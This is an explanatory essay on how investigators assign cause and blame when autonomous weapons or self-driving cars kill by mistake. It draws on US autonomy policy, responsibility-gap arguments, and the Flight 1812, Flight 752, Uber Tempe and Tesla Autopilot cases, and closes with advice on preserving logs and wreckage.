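# Who is to blame when an autonomous system kills: investigating deaths whose causes are disputed

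## What an investigation of an autonomous system has to decide

When a partly or fully autonomous machine, such as a missile battery, an armed drone or a self-driving car, kills someone by mistake, investigators have to establish how the death happened and, in some inquiries, who is to blame. Several parties have usually contributed to the death: the firms that built the equipment and wrote its software, the people who operated it, and the organisation that trained those people and set their rules. The investigators often work for one of these parties. Disputes over cause and blame were already bitter in 1988, when the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and they have returned with the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

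### What the machine did and what a person still had to do

An automated weapon detects, classifies, aims or fires by machine for at least part of an engagement, whether or not a person has to approve the shot. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The machine may find, track, identify and rank the candidates and time the shot, as long as a person chooses the targets.

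A decision-support system fires nothing. It is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions, and a person approves them.

US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, this means that someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. So an investigator who finds that nobody approved a particular shot has not yet found a breach of the rules. The human decision that matters may have come hours earlier, when an officer chose to switch the weapon on in that place.

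A weapon's model alone doesn't determine which category it belongs in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so the drone is semi-autonomous because of policy, not engineering. An investigator therefore needs to know the settings and orders in force on the day, and even these may be disputed. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

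The phrase "specific groups of targets" can also be hard to apply. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones hunt down individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander selected, and therefore whether the commander is responsible for a wrong hit.

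Software that coordinates many weapons makes the categories even harder to apply. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that any program able to select and engage targets without further human intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon, even if separate drones or missiles deliver the force. Under the directive's current wording, people tend to look for autonomy in the drone or missile. That wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Investigators will have to check which version applied to each death.

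### Four places where fault can lie

In an invented case, a missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar picks up an aircraft flying low towards the runway, and the battery sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The battery registers no answer. The software labels the aircraft an attack drone and recommends firing. The operator has twelve seconds to accept or refuse, and she accepts. The aircraft is an ambulance helicopter, and all four people aboard die.

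Investigators then establish four facts, none of them in dispute:

- Hardware: a corroded connector in the battery's receiver blocked the helicopter's first reply.
- Software: a second reply got through four seconds later, but the program had no step for revising a label once it had assigned one.
- Operators: a second page on the display showed a speed and height that fitted a helicopter far better than a drone. The operator did not open it.
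- Doctrine, meaning the standing rules, training, command arrangements and settings under which a crew uses a weapon: headquarters had set the battery to recommend fire after one missed reply instead of two.

If any one of these four factors had been different, the helicopter would probably have landed. This makes such cases hard to close. The software firm can truthfully blame the connector, the connector's supplier can blame the setting, and headquarters can point out that the operator had the right information one page away. Asking whether the deaths would have happened without a given factor gives the same answer for all four, so it cannot show which party deserves the blame.

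The causes of failure listed in the Department of Defense's directive cover most of this scheme. They include malfunctions, software coding errors, human error, and faulty interaction between human and machine, which falls partly under software and partly under operators. The list is open-ended but does not name doctrine. Elsewhere, the directive requires the armed services to review training and doctrine periodically so that crews understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. An investigator who worked only from the list could overlook doctrine.

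The list also includes jamming, decoys and other enemy action, which belongs to none of the four places. Fault can still lie in one of the four, though, because the same directive requires testing against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. A weapon that fails under ordinary jamming therefore raises the question of who tested it and who sent it out.

### Four questions that reports often merge

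"What caused the accident?" can mean at least four things, and official reports slide between them.

An investigation has to establish the sequence of events: when the query went out, when the second reply arrived, what the screen displayed, and when the operator pressed the key. It also has to explain what contributed to the accident. A contributory factor is a condition that helped to bring the accident about, whether or not anyone was at fault for it. The connector, for example, may have corroded between two inspections that technicians carried out on schedule, in which case it contributed even though nobody did anything wrong.

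Fault is a failure to meet a duty or standard. The operator was at fault for not opening the second page if the crew's training required it, but she may not have been if her instructors taught her to trust the label because twelve seconds leaves no time for anything else. A fault also need not contribute to a death. If the operator had skipped a required radio check that could not have reached the helicopter, she would have broken a rule without affecting the outcome.

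Who must pay or be punished is another separate question, and the answer does not always depend on who was at fault. Governments sometimes compensate families while denying any legal liability, as the United States eventually did over the Vincennes. Immunity can also protect a party that was plainly at fault.

### The kinds of inquiry

No single body answers all four questions. The table shows the usual position, based mainly on US practice, though it describes the inquest as it works in England and Wales. Details vary by country.

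| Inquiry | What it can compel | Standard of proof | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | A civil board can inspect wreckage and subpoena witnesses and records; a military one can call on its own service's people and equipment | No courtroom standard; investigators state the causes that they judge the evidence to support | Civil boards publish full reports; armed forces usually keep safety findings and witness statements internal |
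| Command investigation | Statements from service members, who may refuse to incriminate themselves; generally no subpoena over outside firms | More likely than not | Whatever the commanding authority releases, often with classified parts removed |
| Police inquiry | Searches, seizures and arrests under legal authority; suspects may stay silent | Enough evidence to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Little before trial; evidence heard in open court becomes public |
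| Inquest | Witnesses and documents, by order of the coroner | More likely than not | Normally a public hearing and conclusion, which may not appear to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability |
| Civil suit | Documents and sworn testimony from the parties, subject to secrecy claims and immunities | More likely than not | Judgments and much of the court file; settlements are often confidential |
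| International fact-finding | Usually nothing; access depends on the consent of governments | Commonly "reasonable grounds to believe" | A public report, sometimes with suspects' names held back |

A safety investigation aims to prevent similar accidents. Witnesses speak more freely if their words cannot be used to punish them, so the law usually keeps some of their evidence out of disciplinary proceedings and lawsuits. In the United States, a litigant cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report in a suit for damages. A prosecutor or a bereaved family may therefore have to gather the same facts again from witnesses who by then have lawyers.

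Two inquiries can seem to disagree because they apply different standards of proof. In the helicopter case, a command investigation could find it more likely than not that the operator neglected a required check, a prosecutor could decline to charge her on the same evidence, and both could be right. Similarly, a safety report that blames nobody does not clear anybody, because safety investigations are not meant to assign blame.

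An inquiry's power to compel evidence limits what it can find. An army officer running a command investigation can question the operator the next morning, but may be unable to force the software firm to hand over its source code. A civil court could order disclosure, unless the government objected on grounds of secrecy. UN investigators whom the state refuses to admit have to work from outside, using satellite images, weapon fragments and survivors' accounts. A military inquiry can therefore most easily get evidence about the military's own junior personnel, which can bias its findings towards blaming them without anyone intending it.

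### Can there be nobody to blame?

Some philosophers hold that for certain machines the question of fault has no good answer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that we can fairly blame people only for what they control. With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who has control. If a machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is. In his example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

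Machines that keep learning while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by that record. If the rover drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover gathered the data behind its decision on Mars, after he had handed over the program. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

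Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He supposes that an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he considers who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict what a learning system will do. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their officers do not control them but too immature to be blamed. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

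Sparrow makes a large concession, however, for weapons that merely go astray sometimes. He compares them to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place and remains responsible. This concession covers the missile battery in the invented case, which follows fixed rules. Sparrow is less sure about a pilot who fires because an AI display has marked an aircraft as hostile, and that doubt applies to decision-support systems generally.

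The main reply is that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but most people would hold him responsible because he knowingly took the risk. On this view, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in the same position, because the commander foresaw, or should have foreseen, that it might kill civilians. The chapter accepts that there can be a gap in responsibility when the harm was truly unforeseeable.

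This reply is more useful to investigators than the original argument because it replaces a puzzle about machine autonomy with a question they can check against records. Test results, warnings in the manual and reports of earlier near misses all help show what a commander or designer should have foreseen. But the driver chose to drive, while a junior operator who has twelve seconds to act, on a console and settings she inherited, chose very little. The analogy therefore supports blaming those who decided to field the weapon much better than it supports blaming her.

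The chapter also separates the gap from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is very hard to work out who answers for what. Its example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, others had failed to check them, and the ship's design gave little protection. The invented helicopter case is also a problem of many hands.

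### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite error is to blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this error after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the automation handed control back to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. Elish traces part of the blame they received to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. After that, any failure in the handover can only count as the pilot's, because no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot.

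Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the press took up the story only after months of inquiry. She expects moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when little is known except who was at the controls.

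Her evidence concerns public perception more than legal findings. The French investigators of Flight 447 listed system feedback and training among the causes, and it was mostly the headlines that reduced their report to pilot error. But officials can be just as quick to blame the operator. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Within days the public had seen video of the safety driver glancing down, and the city's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal safety investigator, came two months later. It too recorded that the driver had failed to brake in time, but added that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was disabled whenever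 Uber's system was driving.

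## Choosing who investigates

The police chief's first remarks about the Tempe crash and the federal investigators' preliminary report suggested different conclusions. Who runs an inquiry largely determines what evidence it can obtain and which conclusions would embarrass the people writing it. When a machine kills by mistake, the inquiry can be led by the organisation that operated the machine, the firm that made it, a standing independent board, or a foreign or international body.

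### Access and credibility

When the machine is a weapon, an armed force usually operated it. Its officers can interview the crew and read the logs and classified manuals without asking anyone's permission. But their superiors trained the crew and chose the settings, so outsiders will tend to discount a report that blames only the crew.

The maker can rerun its software on the recorded inputs and explain why the system behaved as it did, which is very hard for anyone else to do. But a finding of bad design would expose the maker to lawsuits and lost sales, and its engineers may know little about the orders in force at the time.

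A standing board such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has legal powers, experienced staff and no product to defend. But it has to learn how an unfamiliar machine works from the people who built it, which takes time and leaves it partly dependent on them. Such boards also deal mostly with civil transport, and the NTSB does not investigate purely military accidents.

A foreign or international body has the least reason to protect the crew or the maker, but also the least access, because it needs governments' consent. It may still not be neutral, for instance if a foreign government is investigating the deaths of its own citizens and plans to claim compensation.

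### Flight 1812: a commission and a court disagree

On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, exploded over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people aboard. Ukrainian and Russian forces were holding a joint air-defence exercise that day at a Russian-controlled range in Crimea. Ukrainian crews were firing missiles at target drones, and one of the missiles was an S-200, a long-range Soviet design.

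The S-200 missile steers towards the echo of a radar beam that a ground station keeps on the target. The missile's receiver cannot distinguish a drone from an airliner. If the drone disappears, the beam continues past where it was, and a large aircraft further along roughly the same line will reflect it.

American military officials privately concluded soon after the crash that an S-300, a different type of missile fired at the same time, had destroyed the drone first. In their reconstruction, the S-200 then flew on without self-destructing, locked on to the airliner about 250 kilometres further away and exploded 15 metres above it.

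Both governments involved in the exercise at first ruled this out. A Ukrainian defence spokesman said neither the direction nor the range of the missiles matched the place where the aircraft exploded. President Putin said the weapons in the exercise could not have reached the air corridor. But within about ten days, some Ukrainian officials accepted that their forces had probably shot the airliner down.

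Because the aircraft had fallen in international waters, the air-accident rules gave the lead to the country that registered it, Russia. The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates air accidents in several former Soviet states, ruled that a Ukrainian S-200 had hit the airliner by accident. Russia had a stake in the outcome. It had lost 38 citizens, and its own forces controlled the range, so a finding against a Ukrainian crew was convenient. But the ruling contradicted what Russia's president had told the press and agreed with the American assessment, which Russian officials had dismissed as unworthy of attention.

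Ukraine paid $200,000 for each victim. Its 2003 agreement with Israel, which had lost 40 citizens, stated that Ukraine was not legally responsible. Some relatives refused the money and sued in Kyiv. The defence ministry's representatives argued that no Ukrainian missile could have brought the aircraft down, citing a forensic examination of the debris, radar data and the missile's technical capabilities. In August 2007 an appeal court dismissed the relatives' suit and held that the military bore no liability. The airline, which wanted more than $15 million for its lost jet, also failed in the Ukrainian courts, most recently in December 2012.

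The commission's account is the better supported of the two. American and Russian officials had little reason to help each other, yet they identified the same cause, and some of the officials with the most to lose had conceded it. The ministry also argued that the missile system's IFF equipment would have protected a Soviet-made airliner. This argument is weak because, in systems of this kind, the equipment that sends the query is normally on the ground and the crew uses it before firing. A check on the drone would not have identified an aircraft that the missile picked up later. The relatives' lawyer argued that Ukraine had effectively proved its own fault by negotiating compensation. That argument is also weak, because a government can pay without accepting liability, as happened in the Vincennes case.

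Neither side had the best evidence, which was the main fuselage and the flight recorder inside it. Searchers believed that the fuselage lay about 1,000 metres down, too deep for divers. And a Ukrainian court was judging a Ukrainian ministry, partly on questions about a weapon that the ministry operated.

### Flight 752: a state investigates its own missile

On 8 January 2020 Iran's air defences were on high alert because Iran had fired missiles at US positions in Iraq hours earlier and expected a counterstrike. After Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's international airport, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot it down with a Tor, a mobile short-range missile system, killing all 176 people aboard. Three days later, CTV News reported, Iran admitted that its military had fired two missiles and called it a mistake.

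Iran then led the safety investigation because Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, assigns an investigation to the state where the aircraft came down. This makes sense for an ordinary accident, since that state controls the wreckage and can reach the witnesses, but Annex 13 made no exception for a state whose own forces had shot the aircraft down. Iran kept the lead, although a state may hand the investigation to someone else. Ukraine, for example, passed the inquiry into Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down in 2014, to the Dutch Safety Board. Canada had lost 55 citizens, but the annex allowed its safety board only to appoint an expert, as Fox and Van Themsche (2021) explained in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*. Such an expert may visit the site but otherwise sees mainly what the lead investigator has approved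 for release.

Iran's final report, issued in March 2021, put the launch down to a series of errors by the launcher's operator. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The operator did not align the launcher's direction indicator properly, which left it about 105 degrees out.
2. Nobody corrected the error during the six hours or so that the unit was in place and switched on.
3. The airliner approached from the airport, to the south-east, but appeared on the radar display to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.
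4. The operator took it for a hostile target.
5. He fired without approval from his command.

The geometry works. South-east is a bearing of about 135 degrees, and adding 105 gives 240, which is a little west of south-west.

The Canadian government set up a team of public servants to test this account against open sources and classified intelligence. In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the team accepted much of it. The team judged the misalignment and the misidentification likely, and knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that the operator fired without approval. According to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned* (2021), it also found no sign that Iran had planned the attack.

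The team rejected Iran's claim that the operator's actions were the sole cause. It argued that a misaligned launcher should not have been enough to bring down an airliner. Iran had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace over Tehran open. It rated the risk to civil flights as low, and its only precaution was to require military clearance before each take-off. It did not warn the airlines. Four other airliners left immediately before Flight 752 and faced the same risk. Iran also gave no substantive information about the operator's training, his supervision or how the unit confirmed targets, so outsiders could not tell whether he had broken a sound procedure or followed a poor one.

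Canada had an interest as well. It was preparing to demand compensation, and it set up the team as part of a commitment to hold Iran to account. In a message at the front of the published report, the prime minister accuses Iran of "recklessness, incompetence, and wanton disregard for human life", which is much stronger than the team's own careful wording. Readers cannot check the classified material either, but the main criticism does not depend on it. Anyone could establish that the airspace was open and that airliners were taking off. The team stressed that only Iran had full access to the evidence, the site and the witnesses.

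Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom asked Iran for arbitration in December 2022 under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aircraft. The two sides could not agree on how to organise it, and in July 2023 the four states filed a *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023) at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. Iran objected that the court had no jurisdiction and that the claim was inadmissible. The four states answered in May 2025, according to PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, a timeline from a group representing the victims' families.

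In January 2024 the same states also brought a case before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the Chicago Convention. They accused Iran of using weapons against a civil aircraft in flight. The Council accepted jurisdiction on 17 March 2025, and Iran appealed to the court a month later (International Court of Justice, 2025). The Council's case is on hold until the court rules. The four states filed their written reply to the appeal on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). More than six years after the crash, the parties were still arguing about who may hear the case, and neither body had reached the question of responsibility.

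Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* says Iran's inquiry exposed gaps in Annex 13, the ICAO rules that determine who investigates an air accident. The ICAO Council has since adopted an amendment on conflicts of interest in accident investigations, which takes effect on 23 November 2028, according to PS752 Justice.

### Tempe: a safety board and the prosecutors

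On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had developed the driving system and ran the tests, so it was both maker and operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the system recorded as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

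| Seconds before impact | The system classified Herzberg as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Switched between the two predictions |
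| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Predicted a collision and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times and its drivers had reported meeting such pedestrians.

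The braking delay was deliberate. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, the system waited one second in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when the wait began. After that second, it braked hard only if doing so would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

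Uber had turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and collision warning to avoid radar interference with its own system. Volvo's simulations suggested that these features might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo. The car either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

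The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that she was streaming a video on her personal phone, and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when a machine nearly always works. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

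The county prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber before, on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The file therefore went to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another county. In a March letter, Polk (2019) stated that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She added that the video of the collision probably did not show accurately what had happened, and recommended that an expert analyze what the driver could have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so she returned the file to the original office.

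That office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for leaving her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers also disputed the phone evidence, saying she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested that claim.

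The safety board and the prosecutors agreed about the driver, and the board's report does not show that Uber committed a crime. But an outsider can check much more of the board's work than the prosecutors'. The board published its timeline, its reasoning and its criticisms of the company. The public has one sentence from Polk on why Uber faced no charges, written eight months before the board adopted its report. Anyone who followed only the criminal case would have learned much more about the driver's phone than about the company's choices.

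### Signs of an interested finding

An investigator with something to protect may still be telling the truth, so a report can't be dismissed only because of who wrote it. Iran's explanation that a launcher was misaligned suited its leaders, but the Canadian team, which took nothing in Iran's official reports at face value, still judged it likely. These cases still suggest where such reports need checking.

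One warning sign is a chain of causes that ends at the lowest-ranking person involved. Iran's account was detailed about the operator but vague about who had left the airspace open. A reader can ask who created the situation where one person's error was enough to kill, and whether the report discusses those people's decisions in as much depth as the error.

What a machine is supposed to do is weak evidence of what it actually did. In 2001 the Ukrainian spokesman and the Russian president both cited the missiles' normal range or behaviour, when the question was whether one of them had behaved abnormally. Recorded data or a physical test would have been much stronger evidence.

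Readers should also be less confident in a claim when the reasons for it are missing, whoever makes it. This applies to Polk's letter, to the claims in Iran's report made without evidence, and to some extent to the parts of Canada's analysis that rest on classified material.

Statements that hurt the party making them deserve more weight, such as the Ukrainian officials' admission in 2001 that their own missile had probably hit the airliner. A company's account of its own repairs is harder to judge. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber was in effect admitting that the old software could have been better, but it was also promoting the new version, and the claim came from the company rather than from an independent test.

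### The case against outside investigators

Armed forces have good reason to want to investigate their own weapons. Outsiders seldom know a missile system well enough to tell a fault from normal behaviour, and they may not know which records to ask for. The Canadian team had secret intelligence and experts on this type of weapon, but could still only call the misalignment likely. The NTSB, despite its experience, relied on Uber to supply and play back the sensor data.

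Secrecy is the harder problem, because an enemy might learn from a full report on a mistaken shot how close an aircraft can come before a battery fires, or which signals confuse its receivers. Investigators with security clearances can read the evidence but may not be free to publish it, so the public must again take their word. The inquiry report on the Minab school strike, for example, remains unpublished.

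The lack of expertise is easier to deal with, because the people who know the machine can help an inquiry without running it. In the Tempe case, Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were formal parties to the investigation. The NTSB used their knowledge but wrote its own analysis, and it criticised Uber and the department.

Outsiders have also investigated deaths involving weapons. A re-test by Sandia, a US government weapons laboratory, undermined the navy's finding that a sailor killed in the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa had caused it. The Dutch Safety Board, a civilian body, can investigate military accidents. After a mortar shell killed two Dutch soldiers during an exercise in Mali in 2016, the board found that the defence ministry had skipped safety checks when it bought the ammunition, and the defence minister resigned.

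The best-supported arrangement is for the armed force to preserve and explain the evidence, and for someone outside its chain of command to decide what the evidence means. The support is still fairly thin, because Tempe involved a civilian car and neither the naval gun nor the mortar shell ran on software that its maker could refuse to hand over. Secrecy would also remain a problem, since the government can choose which outsiders receive clearance. Proposals for a standing board to investigate AI accidents face the same problem when the system is military.

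## Securing logs and wreckage

Evidence from an automated machine can disappear long before anyone decides who will investigate. The machine's computer may record over old data, its maker may send a software update, or a crew may restart a console to get it working again. The first people to reach the machine usually work for its operator or maker, so they need to know what to save, even if someone else will interpret it later.

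### A checklist for the first hours

| What to preserve | What it can settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, such as radar returns, video and radio replies | Whether the machine received the information it needed; engineers also need these to replay the event | The files are large, so many recorders keep only a short stretch |
| Internal classifications, with their times | What the software took the object to be, and when it changed the label | The software discards working data when it stops tracking an object |
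| What the screen showed | What the operator could have known | Many systems store the data behind the display but not the picture |
| Operator entries | What the person pressed, opened or left unopened, and when | A restart clears them |
| Software version, settings and orders in force | Whether the machine ran as its testers had approved it, and who chose the thresholds | An automatic update, or a crew that resets the equipment |
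| Communications | Warnings, requests for permission to fire, and signs of jamming | Voice recorders loop, and some radio networks record nothing |
| Physical parts | Broken sensors, corroded connectors and memory chips that may still hold data | Repairs, clearing the site, fire and seawater |

Losing any one of these can shift the blame. In the invented case of the missile battery and the ambulance helicopter, investigators who saved only the console's log would learn that the operator accepted a recommendation to fire. They would need the receiver to find the corroded connector, and the settings file to trace anything back to headquarters. The record of the display matters most to the operator, because it can confirm or contradict what she remembers seeing, as the tapes from the Vincennes did for its crew.

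Physical evidence can outlast a long delay. Searchers took almost two years to find the recorders of Air France Flight 447, nearly 4,000 metres down in the Atlantic, and the data was still readable. The fuselage of Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 was thought to lie about a quarter as deep.

### Overwriting, clocks and copies

Most recorders overwrite their oldest data when the memory is full. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time after the landing, so it recorded over the whole event.

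Cutting the power, however, erases the computer's working memory, which may hold the latest classifications. Leaving the machine on saves that memory but lets the recorder keep recording over older data. It is usually safest to disconnect the machine from its networks first, so that nobody can update or erase it remotely, and then have a specialist decide what to copy before shutting it down.

Clocks that disagree can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the battery's receiver logged the helicopter's second reply at 14:02:09, and the console logged the operator's acceptance at 14:02:11. She seems to have fired two seconds after the helicopter identified itself. But if the receiver's clock was three seconds behind the console's, the reply arrived at 14:02:12 console time, one second after she pressed the key. An ordinary quartz clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains about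 1.7 seconds a day, or 12 seconds in a week, which is as long as she had to decide. Investigators should therefore compare every clock with a reference before they switch anything off, and record the differences. If it is too late for that, they can align the logs using an event that both captured, such as the outgoing query.

Once investigators have the evidence, they need a chain of custody, a written record of everyone who held an item, when they held it and what they did to it. They should examine a copy of a memory chip's data and leave the original chip sealed. A cryptographic hash lets others check that the copy has not been altered. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If an investigator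 gives the hash to the other parties on the first day, they can confirm years later that the file is the same.

While the machine is running, its software can also make the log harder to alter undetected. It computes a hash for each new entry from that entry and the previous hash, so altering entry 40 changes every hash from 40 onwards. Someone who controls the entire log could still recalculate those hashes, so the machine has to send its latest hash to an outside holder from time to time.

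A hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. The file may already have been incomplete then, or its owner may show investigators only part of it.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the maker holds the log

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The couple had been standing beside their SUV, which was parked on the shoulder.

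Within minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", video and data from the moments around the crash, to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. Tesla, the company most exposed to a lawsuit, now held the only complete record that anyone could easily read. When the highway patrol officer on the case asked Tesla for its data, the company did not include the snapshot in what it sent him. He later testified that a Tesla lawyer had told him how to word the request.

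Tesla told the victims' side that it could not find the data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the victims' side then obtained the car's Autopilot computer, had its memory copied, and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years studying Tesla's systems. Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in an index, and the contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them. In the copy, the hacker found traces of the snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla. The company then located the file on its own servers. It said that it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there.

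At the trial, the plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the hazards ahead without warning McGee. Tesla replied that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. On 1 August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The verdict covered two consolidated cases, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

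Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Two groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August.

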